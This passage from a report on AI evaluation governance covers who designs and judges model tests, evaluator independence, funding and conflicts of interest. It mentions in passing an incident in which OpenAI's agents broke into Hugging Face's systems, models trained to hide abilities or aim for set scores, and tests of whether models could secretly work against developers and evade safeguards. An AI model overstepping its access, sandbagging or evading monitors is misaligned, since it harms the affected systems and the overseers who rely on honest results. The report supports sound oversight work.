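These dates fit the idea that METR's question influenced the officials, but they do not prove it. Fears of machines that copy themselves are much older than METR, and the companies' own staff could have proposed the wording. The comparison does show that concern about a danger can spread without the threshold for judging it. If an official text only names self-replication, each company has to decide for itself what result would count as alarming. France's institute has since advised evaluators with limited resources to settle at the start which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

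METR itself moved on to the broader question of whether models can carry out complex tasks without oversight. Its staff were also less confident in the evaluations than the policies relying on them implied. "The evals are not ready," Chris Painter, then its policy director, told TIME in 2024. More than two years later, developers and outside evaluators told NPR that the science still could not ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

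### How far developers converge

AI developers do not all report the same tests in their public announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2 per cent) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in a single release. By subtraction, only about 17 benchmarks (7 per cent) were used by six or more developers.

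They ranked the benchmarks with a formula that prevents a company with many releases from lifting its favourites to the top:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

A benchmark that one developer reports in sixteen releases scores 4, while one that eight developers report once each scores 8. AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, ranked first and appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements analysed. HMMT 2025 ranked fifteenth and appeared in 16 per cent.

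Developers who chose the same benchmark often disagreed about what it measured. LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test, and others listed it under reasoning or work by agents. The use of GPQA Diamond moved further from its original purpose. Its hard science questions were written for studying how people might supervise a model whose answers they cannot check, but developers used it as a general measure of ability. It was the second most popular benchmark in the study.

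A benchmark's popularity is also weak evidence of its quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that report.

Developers are writing more of the benchmarks themselves. They fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. For the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers chose, 64.5 per cent of authors worked in industry, compared with 52.3 per cent for benchmarks of all years.

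None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety, and Baack and colleagues left out system cards, where developers usually report safety tests. Announcements are partly advertising, so each company has a reason to pick the tests on which it looks best. Safety tests may well be more alike, because several developers made the same promises and use the same few outside evaluators. The study is good evidence that the industry has no single common set of tests, but it cannot show how similar the tests for dangerous capabilities are.

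### Whether the testers form an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the wider AI safety field is an epistemic community. In research Ahmed presented at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they traced its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They examined how members spread and develop these ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Members who take jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations spread the ideas further.

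They used a looser definition than Haas did, requiring shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They also studied the safety field as a whole, and many current evaluators work for governments or commercial firms with no connection to effective altruism. So their conclusion does not settle whether evaluators have the four features in Haas's definition.

Evaluators agree most in their causal beliefs and their common policy enterprise. METR, the government institutes and the large developers all treat certain capabilities as a source of danger, and all support testing for them. Their values differ more. NAAIMES describes its purpose largely as trusted adoption, meaning that governments and businesses can use AI with confidence. A researcher who mainly fears human extinction may want the same test but disagree about whether the model should be released.

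The field has yet to agree on standards of evidence. The network's guidance is a step towards agreement, but only for one type of test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making a system's aims compatible with human values. Nine discussed the limits of their results substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field whose members advise others on verification.

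Evaluators differ more in their values than in their causal beliefs, so AI evaluation increasingly looks like a profession in Haas's scheme. The community that Ahmed and colleagues described would be an influential part of that profession.

Celia Ford argued in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual world outside academia, and had perhaps lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. One reader replied in Transformer that the criticism was a few years out of date, because the field now recruits widely and spans companies, government institutes, universities and start-ups. Another, who runs an AI safety training programme, agreed with Ford and complained that colleagues rush to produce work that fits existing assumptions. Both readers could be right, because people who work for different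 employers may still have learned the same approach.

### Harm that depends on use

Many researchers reject capability testing's assumption that the danger of AI lies in the machine's abilities, whatever its users do with it. In Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, critics connect this outlook with a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines might come to dominate people. The critics focus instead on the institutions that use AI. For example, a benefits office might use an ordinary model to flag suspected fraud. The model is far below any capability threshold, but thousands of people may lose their income if the staff cannot overrule it and nobody hears appeals.

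Part of this dispute is about how to define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argued that it conflicts with how people in the field often talk about their work. A narrower definition excludes the benefits office before anyone has compared the size of the harms.

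Some of this criticism has reached the institutes. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing whole applications, because people encounter a model's risks through the products built on it. According to UK AISI, the network's members agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but have not yet agreed on how. Testing the whole benefits application might catch a misleading screen or a missing warning. It would probably still miss the lack of an appeals process, because that process would be part of the office's procedures rather than the software.

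Defenders of capability testing reply that testers cannot wait for evidence from use before studying some harms. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon, the first clear proof might be an attack. Navaie argues more generally that researchers cannot ethically test to failure when a failure might be catastrophic. Access before release is also limited to a few people, while outsiders already study bias and similar harms in public models. It seems sensible for those few to spend their time on dangers that others cannot examine.

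This reply justifies some capability testing before release, but not neglecting everything else. The causal belief is also incomplete, even for the dangers it fits best. For example, how much damage a model does by hacking depends on how quickly its targets repair their software, which no test of the model can measure.

### Who has to prove what

Other critics share the fear of catastrophe but object to the evaluators' place in the system. They argue that testing for dangerous capabilities reverses the burden of proof, because a company may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. They believe anyone who might cause human extinction should first have to show that they will not. UK AISI has said that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as safe. The critics add that without a law that can stop a release, testing uses up money and talent and reassures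 the public while changing little.

Supporters of evaluation reply that in most countries companies may do whatever the law does not forbid, so the public already has to make the case for regulation, and test results help it do so. They add that legislators find it easier to require tests that somebody already knows how to run. For example, when the US Congress required manufacturers in 1962 to prove that new drugs worked before selling them, a regulator with decades of experience was already in place to judge the proof.

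The drug comparison also partly favours the critics, because it ends with a law that puts the burden on the manufacturer. It supports evaluation as a step towards such a law, but gives much less support to the view that voluntary testing is enough.

METR's test for self-replication falls between the two positions. METR tried to rule out a danger by giving a model every advantage and checking that it still failed. This is closer to what the critics ask of developers than waiting for someone to demonstrate harm. The approach works only while models fail by a wide margin. Once a model passes some of the tasks, the case for its safety has to rest on its safeguards or on its lack of any tendency to misuse the ability, and both are harder to test.

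A strict burden of proof would be even harder to meet. Navaie argues for much stricter standards of evidence in this field, but accepts that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. If the law required comprehensive assurance, no developer could provide it, and the rule would amount to a ban. Some of the critics want a ban, but the rest would have to say how much evidence is enough, and they would then need evaluators and thresholds again.

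## Deciding which tests developers run and which outsiders must run

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares four idealised kinds of auditor. A company's internal staff know the product and can see everything, but they serve private interests. Outside auditors chosen by the company can expand quickly to meet demand, but may be lenient because they want repeat business. Those appointed by a public authority have more reason to do careful work, but tendering makes them slow to hire. Public bodies answer to the public and can hold security clearances and legal powers, but they can't easily add staff, and they tend to build skill only in subjects the public worries about.

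### The case for developers' own tests

A developer's working knowledge and computing power are especially useful for finding abilities that appear only rarely. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 200. A tester with 1,000 attempts has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, but an outsider with a quota of 50 has only about a 22 per cent chance and could truthfully report that the model failed every time.

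Some dangers also arise long before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, concluded that developers should give outsiders the same access as employees. Without that access, only the developer's staff can test at that stage. Early access does not guarantee that testers will prevent such incidents, since OpenAI's staff had it and the break-in still happened.

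The developer can also act on what it finds, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in a closed model cannot retrain it. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), Kumari reported that companies were investing in tests they could use throughout development, partly to correct weaknesses during training.

Secrecy is another reason for developers to run some tests themselves. The record of a successful weapons test may amount to a set of instructions, and the risk of a leak grows with each organisation that holds it. Stein and colleagues add that test results could end up in the training data of later models. This argument is weaker where the most sensitive knowledge belongs to governments, because a developer may have no right to see it.

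Most governments leave developers to test their own work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that self-checking is the default in the countries it covers, both for companies that build models and for organisations that use them. Independent review, where it exists, comes at certification rather than during development. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites some legal scholars who think no other approach is realistic while companies have so much more expertise and money than regulators.

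### The case against relying on them

A dangerous result can delay a release or force a company to pay for new safeguards. These consequences can affect the tests even if nobody falsifies anything. The Knight essay draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that routines designed to make a firm efficient can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants.

Interviews with developers give some direct evidence about how they choose which evaluations to run. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 for their study of social impacts. One said that developers often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business results or is compulsory. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad".

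Companies' published reports are consistent with this. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. A lack of good methods may explain why companies say little about privacy, but it cannot easily explain why they stopped reporting things they used to measure. The interviews were few and anonymous, and they did not cover weapons or hacking, where public promises may give companies more reason to test.

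A tester who controls the process can also decide when to stop. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to test for a dangerous ability, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it. A tester who commits to one of them in advance will miss the danger 30 per cent of the time. A tester who tries all four and publishes only the most reassuring result will be able to report no danger 76 per cent of the time. A tester with the same skill and computing power who tries all four and reports any sign of danger will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

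A developer can influence a test even when an outside firm runs it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) places assessments on a spectrum according to whether the developer controls which systems they cover, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the findings gets published. An outside firm that must accept the developer's terms on all three may add little assurance.

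### Four approaches and a sorting procedure

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, proposed a way of matching tests to the people who should create them. They distinguished four approaches, in which "institute" means a government AI safety institute or a similar public body:

| Approach | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| The institute develops the test | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to help other evaluators grow |
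| The institute and hired experts develop it together | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, with extra work to coordinate |
| Third parties develop it with grants from institutes or companies | More evaluators, repeated tests, room to experiment | Weaker quality control and less public accountability |
| The AI company develops it | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest and weaker oversight |

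They announced nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, although their numbered list has only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary knowledge of the danger is
- whether the work involves sensitive or classified information
- how urgently somebody needs the test
- how strong an incentive the test's developer has to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
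- how much it costs to develop
- how much technical skill it takes
- how easily others can verify that it works

Testers most need access when they must adapt their technique to one particular model, or when the company will publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, so testers need to be able to retrain it too. In their worked examples, Thurnherr and colleagues also considered how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is.

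Deciding who should develop a test takes two steps. The first is to identify everyone with the necessary skills, money, clearances and access. The second is to choose the most suitable candidate, considering who would produce an effective test fastest or most efficiently, and who is independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the next question is whether a public body could detect that the test did not work, and how long that would take.

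A company can therefore develop a test despite its conflict of interest if others can check the work. But developers can instruct or train a model to hide particular abilities or to aim for a particular score, so a checker may need to know how the company prepared the model as well as how the test works. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that governments could require developers to register certain internal safety tests before running them. A developer would then find it harder to drop a test after seeing the result.

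The criteria are unweighted and can conflict. When serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the work to whoever is quickest. Developers release models every few months, so almost any test could seem urgent, and the quickest candidate will often be the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues say the framework is not detailed enough for every decision. Their group of fifteen included people from Apollo Research, SecureBio and Britain's institute, all of which could gain work if governments followed the advice.

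### Designing, running and judging

The procedure mainly covers who designs a test. Stein and colleagues separated design from two later jobs, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, the designer chooses or writes the questions. The person who collects evidence puts them to the model and records the answers, which can take a lot of engineering. The judge decides what the scores mean, whether more tests are needed and what the report should conclude.

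Other industries divide these jobs in various ways. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, public bodies and the operators' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

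In the other industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies did more where audits were "critical", meaning that the risk was uncertain, outsiders could be badly harmed, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. On this basis, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that examine a model's internal workings. They thought private firms under public oversight could audit companies' procedures and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. They did not measure how well any of these industries' audit regimes worked.

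Someone who designs a test may still depend on others to run it. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed their tests without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator be able to run and repeat a test without anyone's permission. The finding is still a useful warning to governments that think they can secure an independent result by writing the questions.

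Judging evidence takes different skills from running tests. In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguished producing facts from analysing evidence, and complained that well-known papers on AI auditing merge the two. A security specialist who breaks into a company's network produces a fact, while METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris suspected that outsiders should produce only a small part of the facts in an overall risk assessment and that the company should report the rest. That seems workable only if somebody can check a sample of what the company reports.

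### Two tests with different answers

In the weapons test that Thurnherr and colleagues used as an example, testers check whether a model will give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They try to draw out the model's full ability, with nearly complete access to its internal workings.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied models that summarise case notes for social workers. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made male and female versions of each. Because the two versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Those from Google's Gemma showed the largest differences and played down women's needs more often than men's.

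Applying the eight numbered criteria to both tests gives roughly this:

| Criterion | Weapons instructions | Care summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Rare, and partly inside government | Found among care researchers and staff |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | Personal records held by the local authority |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | High if staff already use the summaries |
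| Incentive to prevent harm | Victims are mostly outsiders, so a public body is needed | People receiving care do not choose the model |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary use is enough |
| Cost | High | Fairly low |
| Technical skill | Specialist | Standard text analysis |
| Verification | Hard, because few people may see the material | Easier, because others can repeat it on their own records |

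The first step of the sorting rules out most academics and small firms for the weapons test because they lack the clearances and access. Thurnherr and colleagues concluded that public bodies should develop the test themselves. Running it without the AI developer is harder, because the developer's staff know how to get the most out of the model. For such work, Stein and colleagues suggested a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior company staff. A public body should then judge the results, because the company stands to lose from a bad result.

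The choice of evaluator can't depend on the subject alone, because two tests about biological weapons may call for different evaluators. If a test measures whether a model helps novices use information that is already public, its designers probably need neither classified data nor deep access. Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments pay several third parties to develop such tests, and perhaps also require companies to develop some that others can verify.

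For the care summaries, the first step rules out the developer, because Meta and Google had the models but not the local authority's records. Reuel and colleagues also note that developers of general models often don't know enough about how people will use them. An outside researcher could design the test, run it on publicly downloadable models, and publish the comparison. The local authority should not be the only judge, because it has its own conflict of interest if it has already bought a summarising tool.

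Rickman's test measured the wording of summaries, but not the harm that wording might cause. To find out whether social workers who read Gemma's summaries gave women less help, an evaluator would need access to staff and their decisions, which a model developer does not have. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) similarly concluded that governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to evaluate effects on society as a whole.

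### What the industry wants from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described how its member companies use third parties. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Our mission* page, these developers fund the Forum's work through member fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board.

One of the three functions the Frontier Model Forum gave outsiders is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. Outsiders may repeat the developer's tests, examine whether those tests measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from the results to the claim that a model is safe. Repeating a test often reveals errors in how the developer ran it, or shows that small changes in wording alter the result. Examining the design alone will miss faults that appear only when somebody runs the test.

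In robustness testing, outsiders apply their own methods or try to defeat the model's safeguards. This can expose a risk that the developer's methods would miss, but the quality of outside methods varies and few people have all the necessary skills. In supplementation, outsiders lend the developer specialist knowledge or extra staff. This may improve the developer's test, but it does not provide an independent check on that test. A count of the external tests in a system card should therefore list supplementation separately.

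ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, which cover all three functions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is confirmation. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this, which is closer to robustness testing. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so most of its work is supplementation.

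The Forum's account suits its members in some respects. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. The Forum allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the robustness testing. None of its three functions gives an outsider a say in whether the company releases the model. But the Forum also admits that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful abilities within reach, a weakness its members had little commercial reason to publicise.

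### What a less expert outsider can do

Outsiders can do some checks with much less knowledge of a model than its developer has. They can compare the tests a company promised with the tests it reported, especially if the company had to register its tests in advance. A statistician can notice when a company has treated a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. Other jobs require no testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would have one kind of body write standards and another make legally binding decisions in disputes between companies and evaluators.

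Outsiders cannot work out facts that only the company holds. Reuel and colleagues found that even good third-party studies of environmental costs depend on developers to reveal how much computing power they used. Some suppliers of computing power would not disclose even a data centre's postal area, which researchers need to estimate the effect of its electricity use.

Less expert testers can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than they can rule it out. If a small team gets a model to produce a working attack, that finding is valid even though the developer has more expertise, but if the team fails, a better-equipped tester might still succeed. A company that wants to remove a safeguard because a model seems harmless therefore needs a test by people who can draw out the model's abilities about as well as the company's own staff can.

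## Choosing and paying independent evaluators

Many of the outsiders qualified to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on a developer's cooperation. Whoever commissions a test has to decide which of these ties matter and what to do about them.

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the company it assesses and a third party if it has none, and they note that people often call both kinds "independent". By this definition, a firm that a developer hires is a second party, and so is even a non-profit that signs an agreement to work for nothing.

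Professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money, and official guidance can be even vaguer. A British toolkit from 2026 advises public bodies to use testers who are "independent from the AI project team", without defining how independent they should be. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading independence instead, and also considers the technology that an auditor uses. If an auditor has one AI model judge another, the two may make the same mistakes.

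A buyer grades an evaluator's ties by listing each one, working out how it could affect this particular test, and choosing a safeguard or a different evaluator.

### What to ask about careers, money and outlook

An evaluator's past jobs are usually the easiest ties to an AI company to find. For example, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research team and its team on readiness for human-level AI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A former employee knows where to look for problems, but may also have friends at the company or have helped write the procedures being examined. The buyer should ask what the person worked on and when they left. Someone who designed a company's biology safeguards should not evaluate them, though that work may matter little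 in a test of a model's hacking ability.

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid offending it, and nobody else may know, because the hope of a future job leaves no record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction. A buyer could write into the contract that the developer may not recruit anyone from the test team for a year.

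Knowing a developer for a long time can have a similar effect. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for an AI audit system, cites strong evidence that familiarity leads auditors to favour the client in their judgements. Partly for this reason, financial auditors are not allowed to help prepare the accounts they check. By the same logic, an evaluator who helped a developer design a test should not review it.

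Evaluators can have financial ties to a client through shares, fees and other business. *Outsider Oversight* reports that auditors who may try to sell a client additional services are more likely to produce favourable audits. A client can also gain control over the questions. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, helped to frame the questions for its own audit, which the auditors called a "cooperative audit". *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting on evaluations, includes questions about how the auditors were selected, whether the company has paid them before, and what financial or competing interests they have. A buyer can ask every candidate these questions and publish the answers with the results.

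An evaluator's outlook is harder to check. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from about the time of OpenAI's o1 model, observed that many prominent evaluators have the same donors as the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect asking for work for organisations their own donors fund. His example was Dan Hendrycks, who was involved both in drafting a Californian AI safety bill and in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thought it had reduced political support for the bill.

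Leicht also described a pressure on evaluators to report alarming results. Journalists and social media users give the most attention to frightening results about what a model can do, and developers may welcome such results because they advertise the model's power. A buyer who looks only for reasons an evaluator might be lenient will miss this pressure.

Belonging to a network is weak evidence of what someone will conclude. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for more research on how to gauge ideological conflicts. Until a better method exists, an evaluator's past reports are probably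 the best guide. A buyer can check whether the evaluator has published results that disappointed its donors or contradicted its own staff's predictions.

### The rules in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has tried to address some of these concerns with rules. It launched in December 2025 with eight founding members, including METR, RAND, SecureBio, AVERI and the non-profit research lab Transluce. In its invitation to the launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations at the event. AEF-1, as the standard is called, sets minimum conditions for these evaluations.

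The standard prohibits fees that depend on an evaluation's result and requires disclosure of potential conflicts of interest, including an evaluator's financial dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues also cite it to argue that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods, so that a developer cannot limit them to confirming its preferred approach.

Under the recusal rule, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it. *Key Institutional Considerations* credits the rule to Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the American testing institute who now works at Transluce, and his colleagues.

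This rule is stricter than the one Brundage and colleagues recommend for a small field. They would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity, and would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. If the only available virologist owns shares in the developer, the stricter rule excludes her, while the more lenient one lets her disclose the shares and test the model under someone else's lead. Brundage and colleagues favor leniency because many frontier developers are private companies, so a former employee may be unable to sell his shares at short notice.

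Neither rule fully covers indirect holdings, such as a pension fund that owns shares in a developer's parent company. A rule about equity in the evaluated company also doesn't cover shares in its competitors, and an evaluator who owns those might gain from a harsh finding.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a further limit to the ban on success fees. An evaluator paid the same whatever it finds may still believe that a favourable report will bring another contract or continued access to models. The rule also comes from evaluators, who have an interest in conditions they can meet. In interviews for *Going pro?*, people at several organisations each suggested that their own was best placed to lead in writing standards.

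### What a fee limit means for a small evaluator

Limiting how much of an evaluator's income any one client may provide can reduce the hope of repeat business. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically consider a firm's independence to be at risk once 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees come from one client. They do not propose a figure for AI.

If an evaluator earns $2 million a year, all of it in equal fees from five developers, each developer pays $400,000, or 20 per cent of the evaluator's income, which breaks both limits.

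| | 10% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most it may earn from one client | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Most it may earn from all five developers | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Income it must find elsewhere | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Fewest clients it needs | 10 | 7 |
| Total income it needs to accept one $400,000 job | $4 million | about $2.7 million |

The 10 per cent limit is hard to meet because few companies build frontier models. A firm that audits restaurants can easily find a tenth client, but an evaluator of frontier models may run out of companies to approach after six. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could also work for companies that build less advanced models. A small evaluator could also split a $400,000 job equally with another evaluator. This would keep both within the limit and give the buyer a second opinion, though coordinating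 the two would take time.

The limit also depends on what counts as income. A non-profit with $1.8 million in donations and a single $200,000 contract gets 10 per cent of its total income, but all of its fees, from that client. A limit based on fees would forbid the contract even though the non-profit could survive losing it, while a limit based on total income would allow it.

Free services complicate the calculation further. If a developer gives an evaluator $400,000 worth of computing power and no money, the evaluator will report no fees from that developer. If the evaluator counts the gift and has $2 million in other income, the developer supplies about 17 per cent of its resources. No percentage measures how much the evaluator depends on access to the developer's models, which it may need even more than the money.

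### Two ways to work with Anthropic

METR says it refuses payment from developers for its assessments so that its income does not depend on what it finds. It does accept free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. METR assessed whether the model could accelerate AI research under an agreement that was unpaid. It disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text.

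Refusing fees removes the direct link between pay and result, but the developer can still decline to share its next model. A developer that can edit the report has another way to influence it. The developer may have legitimate reasons to edit, such as correcting errors or removing secrets, and METR's approval of the text is some protection, but readers still cannot tell which sentences changed. Publishing the evaluator's draft alongside the final version, with only the secrets removed, would show readers the other changes.

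Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside Anthropic, and pays for the work directly. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a partnership in December 2025, under which they run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Anthropic says that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and that it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Some signatories may compete with Accenture for such work, which would give them an interest in the rule. But their argument agrees with the evidence on side services in *Outsider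 Oversight*, and *Key Institutional Considerations* also says that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

A fee limit would not detect this conflict. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on Accenture's services over five years, the yearly $200 million would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A large consultancy can easily meet a fee limit because it sells many other services. A small specialist may exceed the limit even though it has nothing else to sell. Buyers who use only one of the two tests will therefore favour one kind of firm.

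The joint business could influence the evaluation even if nobody at Anthropic asked for a favour, because managers at Accenture would know that a damning report might harm a product their colleagues sell. Accenture could separate the evaluators' pay and promotion from the partnership, but outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether the separation works. The most reliable safeguard would be for someone other than Anthropic to choose the evaluator and for Accenture to take no part in assessing its business partner.

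### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Conflicts of interest can also arise when a developer funds the benchmark used to test its models. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent.

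Tamay Besiroglu, a senior Epoch employee, later said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who paid or that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset. He said Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material and had supported Epoch's decision to withhold a set of problems from OpenAI. He added that OpenAI's staff had publicly described the benchmark as strongly held out, meaning separate from the material used in training.

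None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But readers who saw the score could not weigh that possibility until they knew about the funding and the access, and they had no way to check a verbal promise. The held-out set was a better safeguard, because a model that had memorised the other problems would do noticeably worse on it.

This case suggests two additions to a buyer's checklist: asking what the payment bought, since access to the answers can matter more than the size of the grant, and refusing any contract that hides the funder's name. AEF-1's disclosure rule came a year too late for FrontierMath and mainly covers evaluators, so benchmark developers would need to adopt a similar rule.

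### Where else the money could come from

Each source of funding puts its own pressures on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

The main danger when a developer pays for an evaluation is that it also chooses the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations* compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another. An AI company could similarly approach three evaluators and hire the one with the least demanding plan. Standard contract terms would make this harder, as would requiring the developer to disclose every evaluator it approached.

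A firm can also pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require a firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the authority may appoint the reviewer. For AI, having the regulator appoint the evaluator would protect the finding fairly well, provided the regulator also decided who got the next contract.

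Under philanthropic funding, the developer does not pay the evaluator, but the donor's priorities matter more. A donor who mainly fears biological weapons may fund virology tests and neglect fraud. Large donors can also change their plans suddenly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter that draws on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research had $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The filing does not explain the fall, and a single large grant could account for most of it. But an organisation with such uneven income has a reason to stay on good terms with the few people who might make the next grant.

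Several donors with different concerns would protect an evaluator better than one, and multi-year grants would let it publish an unwelcome result without an immediate threat to salaries. Disclosure also helps, because readers can check who funds the work. RAND publishes a list of donors to the centre where Sarma and colleagues work, screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires staff to disclose theirs. It also states that donors have no influence over its findings, though readers have to take that on trust.

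Government funding means evaluators need not depend on developers or donors, but ministers have interests of their own. *Going pro?* reports that Britain's prime minister urged national regulators to commit to economic growth. A public evaluator could face similar pressure if a harsh report might drive away investment or embarrass a department that had just bought the model. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that it may be wise to insulate the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. A budget fixed for several years and a legal duty to publish would give the same protection to the evaluators themselves.

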